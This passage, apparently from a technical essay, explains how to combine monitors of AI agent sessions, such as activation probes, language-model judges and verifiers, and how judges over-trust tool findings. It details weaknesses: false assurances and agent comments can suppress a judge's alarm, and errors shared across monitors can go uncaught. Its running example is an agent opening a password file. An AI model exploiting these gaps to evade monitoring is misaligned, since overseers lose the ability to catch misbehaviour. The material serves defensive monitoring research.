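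The regression is fitted to all the outputs together, so unlike simple multiplication, it can reduce the weights of components that repeat each other. But one fixed weight per component may not be enough. In the example with shared false alarms, a judge alarm has a ratio of 8 when the probe also raises an alarm and 152 when it doesn't. A builder can handle this by adding an input that is 1 only when both components raise an alarm.

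Because bad sessions are rare, builders often train on a set with a higher proportion of them. In principle this changes only the constant b. After training on equal numbers of good and bad sessions, the company in the running example should subtract 6.91, the natural logarithm of 999, from b. Without this correction, the formula gives a session with two alarms a 99.9% probability of being bad instead of 59%.

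The weights must also be fitted on data where the tools make errors about as often as they do on new sessions. Suppose the probe was trained on the same labelled sessions that are used to fit the weights, and on those it catches 99% of the bad sessions and flags only 0.5% of the good ones. Its alarm then appears to be 198 times as likely on a bad session as on a good one, and a formula fitted to these scores would give a 94% probability that a session with two alarms is bad. On new sessions, the actual probability is 59%.

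To prevent this, the builder divides the labelled sessions into, say, five folds, trains the probe on four and scores the fifth. After five rounds, each with a different fold held out, every session has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it. The builder fits the weights to these scores, then trains the final probe on all the sessions. The computer scientist David Wolpert introduced this procedure, known as stacking or stacked generalisation, in 1992. A judge needs the same precaution if the builder has tuned the judge's prompt on the labelled sessions. Related sessions must stay in the same fold, as in any test of a detector.

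*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) uses stacking to judge whether companies' disclosures comply with accounting standards. Its combiner takes probabilities from three language models and a numerical representation of the text, and was trained on 8,837 human-labelled items. When the less common answers got no extra weight in training, it mostly answered "NA". A combiner for rare misbehaviour could fail in the same way, by learning that "good" is nearly always right. If a builder corrects this by giving bad sessions extra weight, the resulting probabilities need recalibration.

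Stacking also requires the same set of numerical inputs for every case, which is awkward if different sessions use different tools. *Integrating Heterogeneous Echocardiography AI Outputs in Language Space* (2026) avoids this by training a language model to combine written findings from specialised heart-ultrasound models. The language model can interpret units and handle missing items and a varying number of outputs, but a reviewer can no longer recompute the result by hand.

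### What a learned weight means

A weight is the change in log odds when one input rises by one unit and the others stay the same, so it depends on the input's scale. If a judge's suspicion score runs from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, its weight is a hundred times smaller, but its influence is the same.

When inputs overlap, a tool's weight is also a poor measure of how good the tool is on its own. If two judges always give the same verdict, the regression can divide the weight between them in any way and make the same predictions. With nearly identical judges, a small change in the training data can move most of the weight from one to the other.

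A good detector can get a negative weight. In the running example with bell curves, the probe has an AUROC of 0.98 by itself. But if the correlation between its errors and the judge's were above about 0.92, the best formula would subtract the probe's score to estimate and remove the error the two share. So to find out whether a tool is worth keeping, a builder should refit the formula without it and compare recall at the same false-positive rate.

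With a single set of weights, each component also counts the same in every session, even if its reliability varies. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) instead let the weights for several judges vary with the example. Across ten combinations of task and judges, the combined scores' correlation with the reference scores was on average 0.079 higher than with uniform weights, but the best method depended on the task and the judges.

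It can be hard to tell from the components' scores which one to follow. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) compares a trained detector of money laundering with a general language model. The language model alone was right about 433 transactions, 410 of them illicit, and the detector alone was right about 2,123, nearly all legitimate. The detector's average score was 0.13 in the group it got wrong and 0.08 in the group it got right, both far below its alarm threshold of 0.80. *IFRS Compliance Verification* similarly reports that the best model to trust depended on the item's content, not on the models' confidence.

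### When the inputs share their mistakes

No set of weights can supply evidence that the inputs lack. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

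k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and weighting each judge by its accuracy raised this to 72.2%. Independent judges with the same error profiles would have reached about 94%. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat every stable method of combining them, but identifying that judge requires labels. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a similar problem in a different panel, where ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

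Different kinds of components can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a small model built for making decisions. In at least 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

Activation probes may be better tools to combine with a judge. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested combinations of detectors for attempts to get help with weapons, using about 7,000 conversations from human attackers. A probe's scores were less correlated with those of a fine-tuned language-model classifier than two such classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The team chose the weights on the test data, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

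### Whether fused scores make better alarms

Gao tested fusion in four settings, each with three monitors. The observable monitor used what an outsider could see, which in the simplest setting was only the words of the input. In the other three settings, it also used forecasts from a general language model with 14 billion parameters. The activation monitor was a probe. The joint monitor combined the other two with weights fitted to out-of-fold scores.

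The settings were high-stakes requests, requests a model would refuse, planted instructions an agent would carry out, and browser tasks an agent would fail. Each cell gives the results for the observable, activation and joint monitors, in that order.

| Target | AUROC | Recall with a 5% limit on false alarms | Recall with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 0.940 / 0.945 / 0.957 | 38% / 50% / 64% | 67% / 65% / 74% |
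| Refusal | 0.899 / 0.934 / 0.935 | 61% / 72% / 72% | 74% / 78% / 78% |
| Planted instruction | 0.786 / 0.803 / 0.799 | 5% / 5% / 3% | 58% / 53% / 58% |
| Browser task failure | 0.850 / 0.874 / 0.871 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |

Fusion helped most with high-stakes requests. At the 5% false-positive limit, the joint monitor's recall was 26 percentage points higher than the observable monitor's, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 43. At the 10% limit, the gain was 8 points and could have been due to chance. The thresholds were cautious, and the actual false-positive rates at the 5% limit were 0.3% for the observable monitor and 0.7% for the joint one. Part of the gain at that limit may therefore come from the joint monitor's slightly looser threshold.

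For refusals, the joint monitor beat the observable monitor by 11 points at the 5% limit, with fewer false alarms. But the probe alone did equally well, so almost all of this gain came from the probe rather than from the combination. Of the 969 test requests, 207 had also appeared in the training data. On the 762 new requests, the joint monitor still beat the observable monitor by 8 points and again only matched the probe.

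For planted instructions, fusion did not help. In cross-validation on the training data, the joint monitor had already scored a lower AUROC than the observable one, 0.888 against 0.902. Gao had fixed the design in advance and ran the test anyway. At the 10% false-positive limit, the two monitors caught the same 22 of 38 positive cases and had the same false-positive rate, which was twice the limit.

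In the browser setting, Gao could not make use of the higher AUROC because the 23 independent groups of harmless sessions available for calibration were too few to set a threshold. By the 3/*n* rule for tests without errors, a 5% limit on the false-positive rate requires about 60 groups and a 10% limit about 30, even with the threshold at the groups' highest score.

Better scores therefore produced better alarms in two settings, but the alarms still fell short of Gao's standard of at least 80% recall at both false-positive limits. Gao chose that figure, and a company with no other way to catch misbehaviour might accept less. Ranking can also get worse while alarms improve, as happened in a further experiment on refusals. Training the probe to rank well only in the range of 0% to 10% false positives lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but raised recall at the 10% limit from 78% to 81% and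 reduced false alarms. However, Gao had already seen the test results, and a version designed for the 5% limit did much worse than the original.

Gao also points out that activations are computed from the text, so a perfect reader of everything the model received would learn nothing more from a probe. The gain from adding a probe depends on how much the other monitor misses. A builder should measure that gain with the judge the company will use, because a gain over a word-counting classifier may disappear when the probe is added to a strong judge.

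### Weights when labels are scarce

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) studied how to weight many unreliable components with few labels. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and the task was to pick a correct one using scores from 33 verifiers. Some verifiers were language-model judges, and the others were reward models, which are trained to score answers according to human preferences.

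With labels for every answer, learned weights beat a plain average by up to 11.2 percentage points. With logistic regression, raw scores beat yes-or-no votes by 2.9 to 6.4 points. With only 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by about 20% on average. On a set of mathematics problems, logistic regression with so few labels picked a correct answer 70.5% of the time, compared with 78.0% for taking the model's first answer.

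The team's own system, Weaver, estimates the verifiers' error rates mostly without labels, from how often they agree. If two verifiers err independently, the rate at which both approve an answer depends only on their error rates and the share of answers that are correct, so each pair of verifiers gives an equation. Three or more verifiers give enough equations to solve for the error rates, provided most verifiers are better than guessing. Weaver then applies Bayes' theorem, multiplying the resulting probabilities together.

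Weaver picked a correct answer 87.7% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. Taking the most common answer gave 72.2%, and picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 91.9%. Accuracy was 79.0% when any verifier score above 0.5 counted as approval. Using 1% of the labels to set the threshold raised it to 84.5%, and using 5% raised it to 87.5%. In a separate comparison, removing verifiers that approved nearly everything or nearly nothing raised accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. A builder with few labels may gain more from setting thresholds and removing bad verifiers than from fitting weights.

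Weights helped more in Weaver than in Kohli's experiment, probably because Weaver's verifiers differed more from one another than Kohli's judges did. The verifiers' success rates were up to 37.5 percentage points apart, and the average correlation between their scores was only about 0.03. The error rates of Kohli's nine judges were within about 7 percentage points of each other, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer one judge over another.

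Weaver's method probably would not work for rare misbehaviour. Between 43% and 83% of the answers in its benchmarks were correct, whereas a random 1% of the company's sessions would contain one bad session on average. Shared mistakes would also do more damage. The probe and judge would both flag about 122 of the 100,000 sessions if they erred independently, but about 572 if they shared false alarms as in the earlier example. A method that assumes independence would treat the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy, and could learn to detect whatever triggers false alarms in both components.

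### Weighted sums and hard gates

In a weighted sum, strong evidence on one side can cancel evidence on the other. That is useful for uncertain signals but risky for verified facts.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds two verifiable checks to a reward model that scores answers by human preference. The total is a weighted sum of the preference score and the score from each relevant check, with every weight set to 1.0. A language model chooses which checks to run. The first check looks for factual differences between two answers and gathers evidence on them. The second writes and runs a short program to test requirements such as a length limit.

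The best version chose the better of two answers 72.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the preference model alone. To find the source of the gain, the team replaced each check with a single score from the same language model. Replacing the factual check lowered accuracy on one benchmark of factual errors from 73.1% to 54.0%, and replacing the program check lowered accuracy on a benchmark of explicit requirements from 75.5% to 60.4%. The weights were the same throughout, so the gain came from the new evidence the checks provided.

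Adding the scores can still let a pleasant style outweigh a broken requirement. Suppose both kinds of score run from 0 to 1. An answer that breaks one of two requirements might get 0.5 from the check and 0.9 for its style, a total of 1.4. A dull answer that meets both requirements might get 1.0 and 0.3, and lose with 1.3. When Peng and colleagues ran only the check that suited each benchmark, accuracy rose to 76.7% on the factual benchmark and 77.5% on the one with explicit requirements. They conclude that the right check alone may do better than the full system in well-defined cases.

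A hard gate, which is a rule applied before the scores are summed, prevents this kind of compensation. In the running example, the agent's comments can influence the judge. If they stop the judge from raising an alarm, the log odds fall by 5.98, which is more than the whole effect of the probe's alarm, and the reported risk drops from 59% to 0.4%. With a gate, such comments cannot override a verified finding.

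A gate is equivalent to an infinite weight, and error rates alone can rarely justify using one. For a single finding to raise the risk from 0.1% to 99%, it needs a likelihood ratio of about 99,000. Even a tool that catches every bad session would need a false-positive rate below about 1 in 99,000. To establish that at 95% confidence, the company would have to test about 300,000 good sessions without a false alarm. Gates therefore suit verifiable findings, and they also suit actions that company policy forbids whatever the reason. The company can apply such gates first and use the weighted sum for every session that passes them.

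### When the weights go stale

A formula with fixed weights keeps using the old error rates after a distribution shift. Suppose the shift described earlier lowers the probe's recall to 60% and raises its false-positive rate to 20%, so the likelihood ratio of its alarm falls from 18 to 3. The judge is as accurate as before, and the two still err independently.

For a session with two alarms, the formula still multiplies 18 by 80, which gives a risk of 59%. It should multiply 3 by 80, which gives odds of 240 to 999, or 19%. The number of such sessions rises from 122 to 248. The formula implies that about 146 of them are bad, but only 48 are. If the company automatically pauses every agent whose calculated risk exceeds 50%, it will now pause 200 good sessions instead of 50.

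The formula also underestimates other risks, because the lack of a probe alarm is now weaker evidence that a session is good. When only the judge raises an alarm, the formula estimates a 0.8% risk, but the true risk is 3.9%. This group now contains 32 of the 100 bad sessions, and a company that reviews only sessions with an estimated risk above 2% would miss all 32.

However, the order of the four groups in the table has not changed, so a company that reviews sessions from the top of the ranking until its reviewers run out of time would still start with the right ones. The reported probabilities become inaccurate before the ranking does, so any automatic action that depends on them needs regular checks against reviewed sessions. If reviewers confirm 48 of 248 flags when the formula predicts 146, the weights are out of date.

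A Bayesian sum is easy to repair if the errors are independent. The builder remeasures the probe and changes its two weights, from 2.89 to 1.10 for an alarm and from −2.25 to −0.69 for silence. Regression weights have to be refitted together because each depends on the other inputs.

### Equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that learning the weights is often unnecessary. He put the inputs on a common scale, gave each the correct sign and added them with equal weights. On several datasets, including one on graduate students' grades, these sums predicted new cases better than sums with weights fitted by regression or human experts did.

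One reason is that moderate changes in the weights often have little effect. In the running example with bell curves, the best weights catch 97.6% of bad sessions at a false-positive rate of 1%, and equal weights on standardised scores catch almost the same share. Giving the weaker probe twice the weight of the judge still catches 96%. The loss is greater under a stricter limit of 50 false alarms, where the same weighting reduces recall from 85% to 77%.

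Fitted weights also fit noise in the training data. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports that a tuned blend of a small and a large judge model reached 83.2% accuracy on the data used to tune it but 80.2% on held-out data, where eight runs of the large model alone reached 81.5%. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a method trained on about 2,900 examples to predict a range for the correct score gave wider ranges with features from three judges than with features from the best judge alone.

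In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues found that equal weights were also close to the best choice for combining the scores of a probe and a classifier. The system Anthropic designed for production uses weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

But equal weights are a poor choice when some inputs are bad. In the experiments with Weaver, a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models picked a correct answer 69.1% of the time, and the most common answer was correct more often. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the true labels to select the best verifiers, the best plain averages beat the most common answer by a mean of 15 points. The choice of inputs mattered more than their exact weights, which agrees with Dawes. A company with only a few dozen labelled bad sessions should therefore use them to exclude weak tools. It should then start with equal weights and switch to learned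 weights only if those do better on held-out sources.

### Formulas, experts and broken legs

A company could also give all the scores to an expert, whether a person or a language model, and ask for an overall judgment. Research on human experts suggests that a formula usually combines the same evidence better. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians with simple statistical rules. In all but one, the rules were about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate.

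William Grove and colleagues (2000) reached a similar conclusion in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, an analysis of 136 studies in medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. More experience did not remove the difference. Experts may change the weights from case to case without a good reason, whereas a formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs.

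These studies concern people, and a language model may combine evidence better or worse than a clinician. They also compare ways of combining evidence, not ways of collecting it, so a company can use a language model to read the session and score how suspicious it is, then use a formula to combine that score with the others.

Meehl described an exception. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that the professor has broken a leg. The formula has no input for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data, but anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction. In the billing example, the equivalent would be a sentence in the request authorising the agent to open the password file.

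People who are allowed to override a formula tend to find exceptions too often. A builder can limit this by accepting only exceptions that rest on a specific, verifiable fact. For example, the judge could dismiss an alarm about the password file only if it quotes the sentence that authorised the access and a program confirms that the sentence comes from the user's request, not from text the agent wrote.

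## Testing whether the judge trusts the tools too much

When a judge reads the tools' findings in its prompt, no formula sets how much each finding counts. To test for over-trust, a builder has to give the judge incorrect findings and see whether its verdicts change.

### The matched-evidence test

The test changes only the tool's finding and keeps the rest of the case the same. In the billing session, the command log shows that the agent opened the password file. A builder can run the judge on this session three times with the same request, code changes and log. The first prompt contains no report from the log check, the second contains the true report, which gives the line where the agent opened the file, and the third contains a false report that the agent opened no protected files. To test a false alarm, the builder needs a session in which the agent behaved well but the log check wrongly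 reports that it opened the file.

The judge can refute either false report by reading the log. If the log were missing from the prompt, believing the report would be reasonable, so the test would not measure over-trust. Frequent agreement with a tool doesn't establish over-trust, because the tool may be right. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), which covers Android kernel drivers, a language model with the final say mostly followed a static analyser. When it occasionally disagreed, it removed confirmed bugs from the results.

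The main comparison is between a false report and a true report about the same point. Any report about the password file draws the judge's attention to that file, whether or not the report is correct. Comparing a false report only with no report would therefore mix the effect of the added attention with the effect of the error.

The builder also needs results for the judge alone, to see whether a false finding does harm or merely fails to help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave agents questions to answer by searching a set of encyclopedia pages. The prompt and available actions stayed the same, but the searches returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or nothing. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with correct evidence, 4.7 with misleading evidence and 22.3 with none. Without the last score, a builder could not tell that misleading results were worse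 than none.

The tool alone is the other baseline. In the running example, a judge that simply repeated the probe's finding would have a recall of 90%, compared with 80% when it works without the probe, but the probe alone already has a recall of 90%. Such a judge would also raise the probe's 4,995 false alarms. It would catch none of the 10 bad sessions that the probe misses, whereas an independent judge would catch 8 of them.

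Every case appears in both versions, so the builder can count the verdicts that change between them. If false findings had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and six changed verdicts would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. If a false assurance reverses 11% of verdicts, the builder needs about 55 cases to expect six changes, and considerably more to be confident of getting six.

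### False notes about vulnerable code

Liu and Gao ran this test on eleven model configurations from four vendors. Their cases came from PrimeVul, a dataset that pairs real C and C++ functions that have a security flaw with the same functions after developers fixed them. The whole study used 916 pairs and 16,572 audits. The main experiment used 187 pairs from 60 projects, including the Linux kernel. The flaws included reading past the end of an array.

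For each sensitive operation, the analyser listed the conditions that hold whenever the program reaches it, and any concern about a missing check. The team then varied these notes in six ways:

| Notes in the prompt | Content | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge sees only the code | 374 |
| All, true | Everything the analyser reports | 374 |
| Relevant, true | Only operations affected by the fix | 189 |
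| Irrelevant, true | Only other operations that have a concern | 183 |
| False assurance | Flawed functions, with invented guarantees in place of the relevant concerns | 83 |
| False alarm | Fixed functions, with notes that deny a check is present or effective | 97 |

A false assurance might claim that line 12 checks an index when that line contains only a return statement. The judge could therefore refute such assurances by reading the function.

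True notes barely helped. Showing all of them raised accuracy by 2 percentage points in both configurations that received them, and restricting them to the relevant operations raised it by 6 points for deepseek-chat. All of these gains could be due to chance. *ProofPatch* (2026) reports a similar result for a judge that decides whether a formal mathematical statement matches its informal version. Adding evidence from a proof checker to the prompt left accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.0% compared with 84.5%, because the judge already flagged most of what the evidence covered. Using the evidence to override the judge instead changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better. This gives some support for applying verifiable findings as a hard rule and not only including them in a prompt.

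The effect of false notes depended on their direction. The table gives the share of correct verdicts with true relevant notes, then with false ones, for the first four configurations Liu and Gao tested.

| Model | Flawed functions, false assurance | Fixed functions, false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
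| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat misjudged ten flawed functions it had otherwise judged correctly, and correctly judged one it had otherwise misjudged. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was similar but was measured on only 29 functions. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of the seven models tested later, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and significantly raised it in two.

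The models' written answers suggest a reason. When a note claimed a check was missing, the models tended to look for the check, find it and dismiss the note. When a note claimed a check was present, they more often repeated the claim and moved on to other operations. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%.

A false assurance might also be harder to refute, since the judge has to establish that something is absent. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat in a separate call to check each claim against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually refute both kinds when asked to check. False assurances were still somewhat harder. In 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false alarm for 48 of the fixed functions, but every false assurance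 for only 36 of the flawed ones.

In this comparison, replacing a flawed function's true notes with false ones both removes a correct warning about the missing check and adds a false assurance. When the team deleted the assurances from the false notes, leaving a list of operations with no relevant warning, detection did not improve. The loss of the correct warning may therefore account for much of the drop in detection. Anyone repeating the comparison could help separate the two effects by also testing the same functions with no notes.

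The prompt also described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", which gave the models a reason to believe it. Builders who describe a tool this way should expect the model to defer to it somewhat, and should test a prompt that gives the tool's measured reliability instead.

### Measuring the asymmetry

Accuracy is a poor measure of deference because it depends on how readily a judge flags things. A judge that calls nearly every function vulnerable has little room to be swayed by a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards their own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

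assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for flawed functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for fixed functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

P is the share of replies that give the verdict. An asymmetry above zero means the judge follows false assurances more than false alarms.

For deepseek-chat, detection of flawed functions fell from 75% to 64%. Assuming every reply contained a verdict, the share judged safe rose from 25% to 36%, an assurance shift of 0.11. On fixed functions, the share judged vulnerable fell from 33% to 21%, an alarm shift of −0.12. The asymmetry is therefore 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23, though the exact value is slightly lower because the model gave no verdict on two of the ten functions it no longer detected as flawed. The negative alarm shift means that false alarms led the model to clear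 more fixed functions than true notes did.

Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing the first four configurations' results, so they fixed the hypothesis and analysis before testing seven new models. The asymmetry averaged 0.16 across the seven (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive in six. The exception, kimi-k2.6, called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes' claims.

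The measure reduces the influence of a judge's general leaning but does not remove it. The size of the effect also varies with the sample. False assurances seemed to have no effect on qwen-plus on the main set, but they lowered its detection from 89% to 78% on 141 new flawed functions. In the pooled data for the two models tested on several sets, false assurances lowered each model's detection by 8 points. This 8-point drop is a better guide to the likely effect than the 19-point maximum, which comes from a single small sample. It would reduce the judge's recall in the running example from 80% to 72% on sessions with a false assurance.

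In these tests, the judges read short functions in isolation, mostly with their reasoning mode switched off. In agent oversight, the line that refutes an assurance may be thousands of lines away in a log. The false notes were also easy to refute, while errors from production analysers may be subtler. Both differences could make over-trust worse, but the study doesn't measure by how much.

### A record with missing entries

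Tools often mislead by leaving out information. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet standards, which their publisher sometimes replaces with newer ones. The judge had to decide whether an answer cited a standard that was still in force on a given date. It saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards, but the team had removed sentences saying that one replaced the other. It could also see a line from a record of which standards had replaced which.

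The team took 48 replacements from the publisher's index and, for each one, wrote an answer that wrongly cited the replaced standard. They also wrote correct answers that cited the new standard, the old standard on a date before its replacement, or a standard that a newer one had updated without replacing. A judge that objects to every old document would fail on the last two kinds. In a pilot, the model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 wrong citations but also objected to 43 of the 48 old citations that were correct on their date.

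With a complete record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong citations. A simple program that looks up each citation in the record would catch all 48, so we learn almost nothing about the judges from this result. The team then removed half of the replacements from the record. For the 24 affected standards, the lookup program catches nothing, so a judge can catch those errors only by reading the texts.

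The first number in each cell is how many of these 24 wrong citations the judge caught, and the second is how many of the 48 updated standards it wrongly said had been replaced.

| Record in the prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 9 | 13 / 6 |
| "In force" | 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| "No replacement recorded" | 6 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 11 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
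| "In force", labelled as an unverified note | 18 / 4 | 24 / 10 | 17 / 9 | 2 / 1 |
| "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 7 | 5 / 1 |

Every judge caught fewer wrong citations with the incomplete record than without it. In nearly all the misses, the judge did not mention the conflict between the record and the texts. All four judges also did worse when the team removed a different random half of the links, although 12 of the 24 affected standards were the same in both draws.

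The line "no replacement recorded" was true, yet it did nearly as much damage as the false "in force". To be misled by it, the judges had to assume that any replacement would have been recorded. That assumption was reasonable, because the prompt presented the line as the result of a record lookup and gave no hint of gaps. But the damaged record showed no replacement for half of the replaced standards, as well as for all of those still in force. The line therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and should only have halved the odds that a standard was out of date. Gemini treated it almost as if the record were complete, in which case the ratio would be zero.

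Labelling the record as unverified, or warning that it was incomplete, restored most or all of the lost catches for three of the judges. The false alarms also came back, and no wording can prevent this, because the record shows the same line for a replaced standard with a missing entry as for an updated standard that is still in force. The judge has to tell them apart from the texts, where it makes its usual mistakes. An ideal judge would still flag somewhat fewer standards with a record than without one, because the absence of a replacement entry halves the odds that a standard was replaced. GPT-5.5 flagged at least as many as it had without one, which suggests that it had stopped treating that absence as evidence.

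Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the judge gave the right reason, which matters most for false alarms. When three of the judges had only the texts, they raised some objection to about 40% of the correct answers that cited the new standard, but never claimed that the standard was out of date. Counting every objection would have made these judges look far worse at the task than they were.

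The study covers only 36 distinct replacements across the two draws, too few to rank the judges. The replacements may also be unusually easy to spot from the texts, since 33 of the 48 pairs have nearly identical titles. Every updated standard that a judge wrongly flagged in the texts-only test had such a title, so the judges may have taken similar titles as evidence of replacement. Some of these flags are defensible, because the newer document introduced a new version of the protocol. The team also removed links at random, whereas a real record is more likely to lack recent changes or changes from a particular source.

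### Agents given corrupted tool results

Other studies have corrupted the results that agents receive from their tools, but the figures from those studies do not transfer directly to judges. An agent calls a tool to get information it lacks, so accepting a wrong result is not always over-trust. An agent can also call the tool again, but a judge usually gives one verdict on evidence that someone else collected. And a judge can fail by rejecting correct work, so its test must include cases where the work is correct.

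In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) address part of the first difference by separately counting questions that a model can answer without a tool. They tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They replaced part of each tool's result with a plausible error. On questions they had answered correctly alone, the models adopted the error in 56.4% of cases with search, 26.8% with summaries and 33.5% with code. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, adopted search errors on 33% to 40% of these questions.

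Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs in which they went on to adopt a wrong calculation, and stated the correct value in 64% to 73% of those runs. Across search and code, only 4.2% of final answers that adopted an error warned the user. So a builder who finds doubts in a judge's reasoning can't assume the verdict reflects them.

Yang and colleagues also found that six models adopted wrong calculations in 40.2% of cases when the calculations came from a tool call, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The difference was small for search and summaries. The agents' access to tools also differed between these versions, so the way the output was presented may not alone explain the gap. Still, a judge that will call tools during a review should be tested with tool calls, because a test with pasted findings could underestimate how often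 it accepts wrong results.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) studies a setting closer to that of a judge. Its agents analysed small data tables with a tool that returned altered results. For example, the tool might report the right revenue figure but attach it to the wrong shop. The agents could reread the original data, so evidence of the error was always available in principle. Across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks, such changes lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points.

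The same experiments show why a test of checking needs a plain retry for comparison. When only the first tool result was corrupt, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of tasks with one attempt and on 100% with a fresh second attempt and no instruction to check anything. A second attempt with instructions to verify the first answer scored 90%, although human scoring of a 20-task subset found no difference between the two kinds of second attempt. The benefit came largely from seeing clean evidence. In a controlled version, a second attempt, with or without an instruction to review the earlier work, was right in at least 47 of 48 runs when the new evidence was clean and in none when it was corrupt.

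In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) compared compulsory and optional checking on 31 mathematics problems. Corrupted tool results lowered the accuracy of two Claude models from 100% to 72% and 81%. A compulsory prompt to reconsider the answer brought both back to 100%. An optional reviewer left them at about 80%, and the models called it in only 7 of 54 runs. Compulsory checking also led each model to reject one of 31 correct tool results, but this did not change the final answers. The problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and some agents recovered by repeating the call and receiving the true result. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models neglect optional checks than that compulsory reflection would stop a judge from trusting its tools too much.

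### Judges that see an earlier score

In a cascade, a builder may want to show the judge the probe's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests how an earlier score affects a new judgment. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, in 192,000 attempted evaluations. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, drawn at random from below the acceptance threshold of 4.

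Average ratings fell in all eight models, and in seven the fall was too large to attribute to the choice of texts. The largest drop was 0.71 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. For code review, the average drop across models was only 0.05. In closer tests of a few models, whether there was a previous score mattered much more than its exact value. The effect also appeared in a company's classification data, where judges given a wrong earlier label switched 10% of their correct verdicts to that label.

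A low score resembles an alarm, and here false alarms swayed the judges, unlike in Liu and Gao's results. One likely reason is that Liu and Gao's alarms named an operation and a missing check, which the judge could look for, while a bare score gives the judge nothing specific to look for. A probe score of 0.83 has the same problem, so a builder should not assume that judges will recognize a probe's false alarms. The cause is somewhat uncertain, because the prompt with the score also contained an attempt number, and every previous score was low.

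In the running example, such anchoring would undo much of the cascade's benefit. The judge reads 4,995 good sessions flagged by the probe. If seeing the flag raised the judge's false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, people would receive 150 false alarms instead of 50, and precision would fall from 59% to about 32%, assuming recall did not change. The effect is not universal. Shah and colleagues cite work in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. The builder can measure the effect by running the judge on the same flagged sessions with and without the score in the prompt.

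### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows how much deepseek-chat's detection of flawed functions changed when the notes contained false assurances. The first four rows come from the main set of functions and the rest from a separate development set.

| Remedy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tell the judge to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 |
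| Present assurances as claims to verify | +18 |
| Remove all assurances | No effect |
| Print the source line that each note cites | No effect |
| Check each claim in a separate call and withhold refuted claims | +6 |
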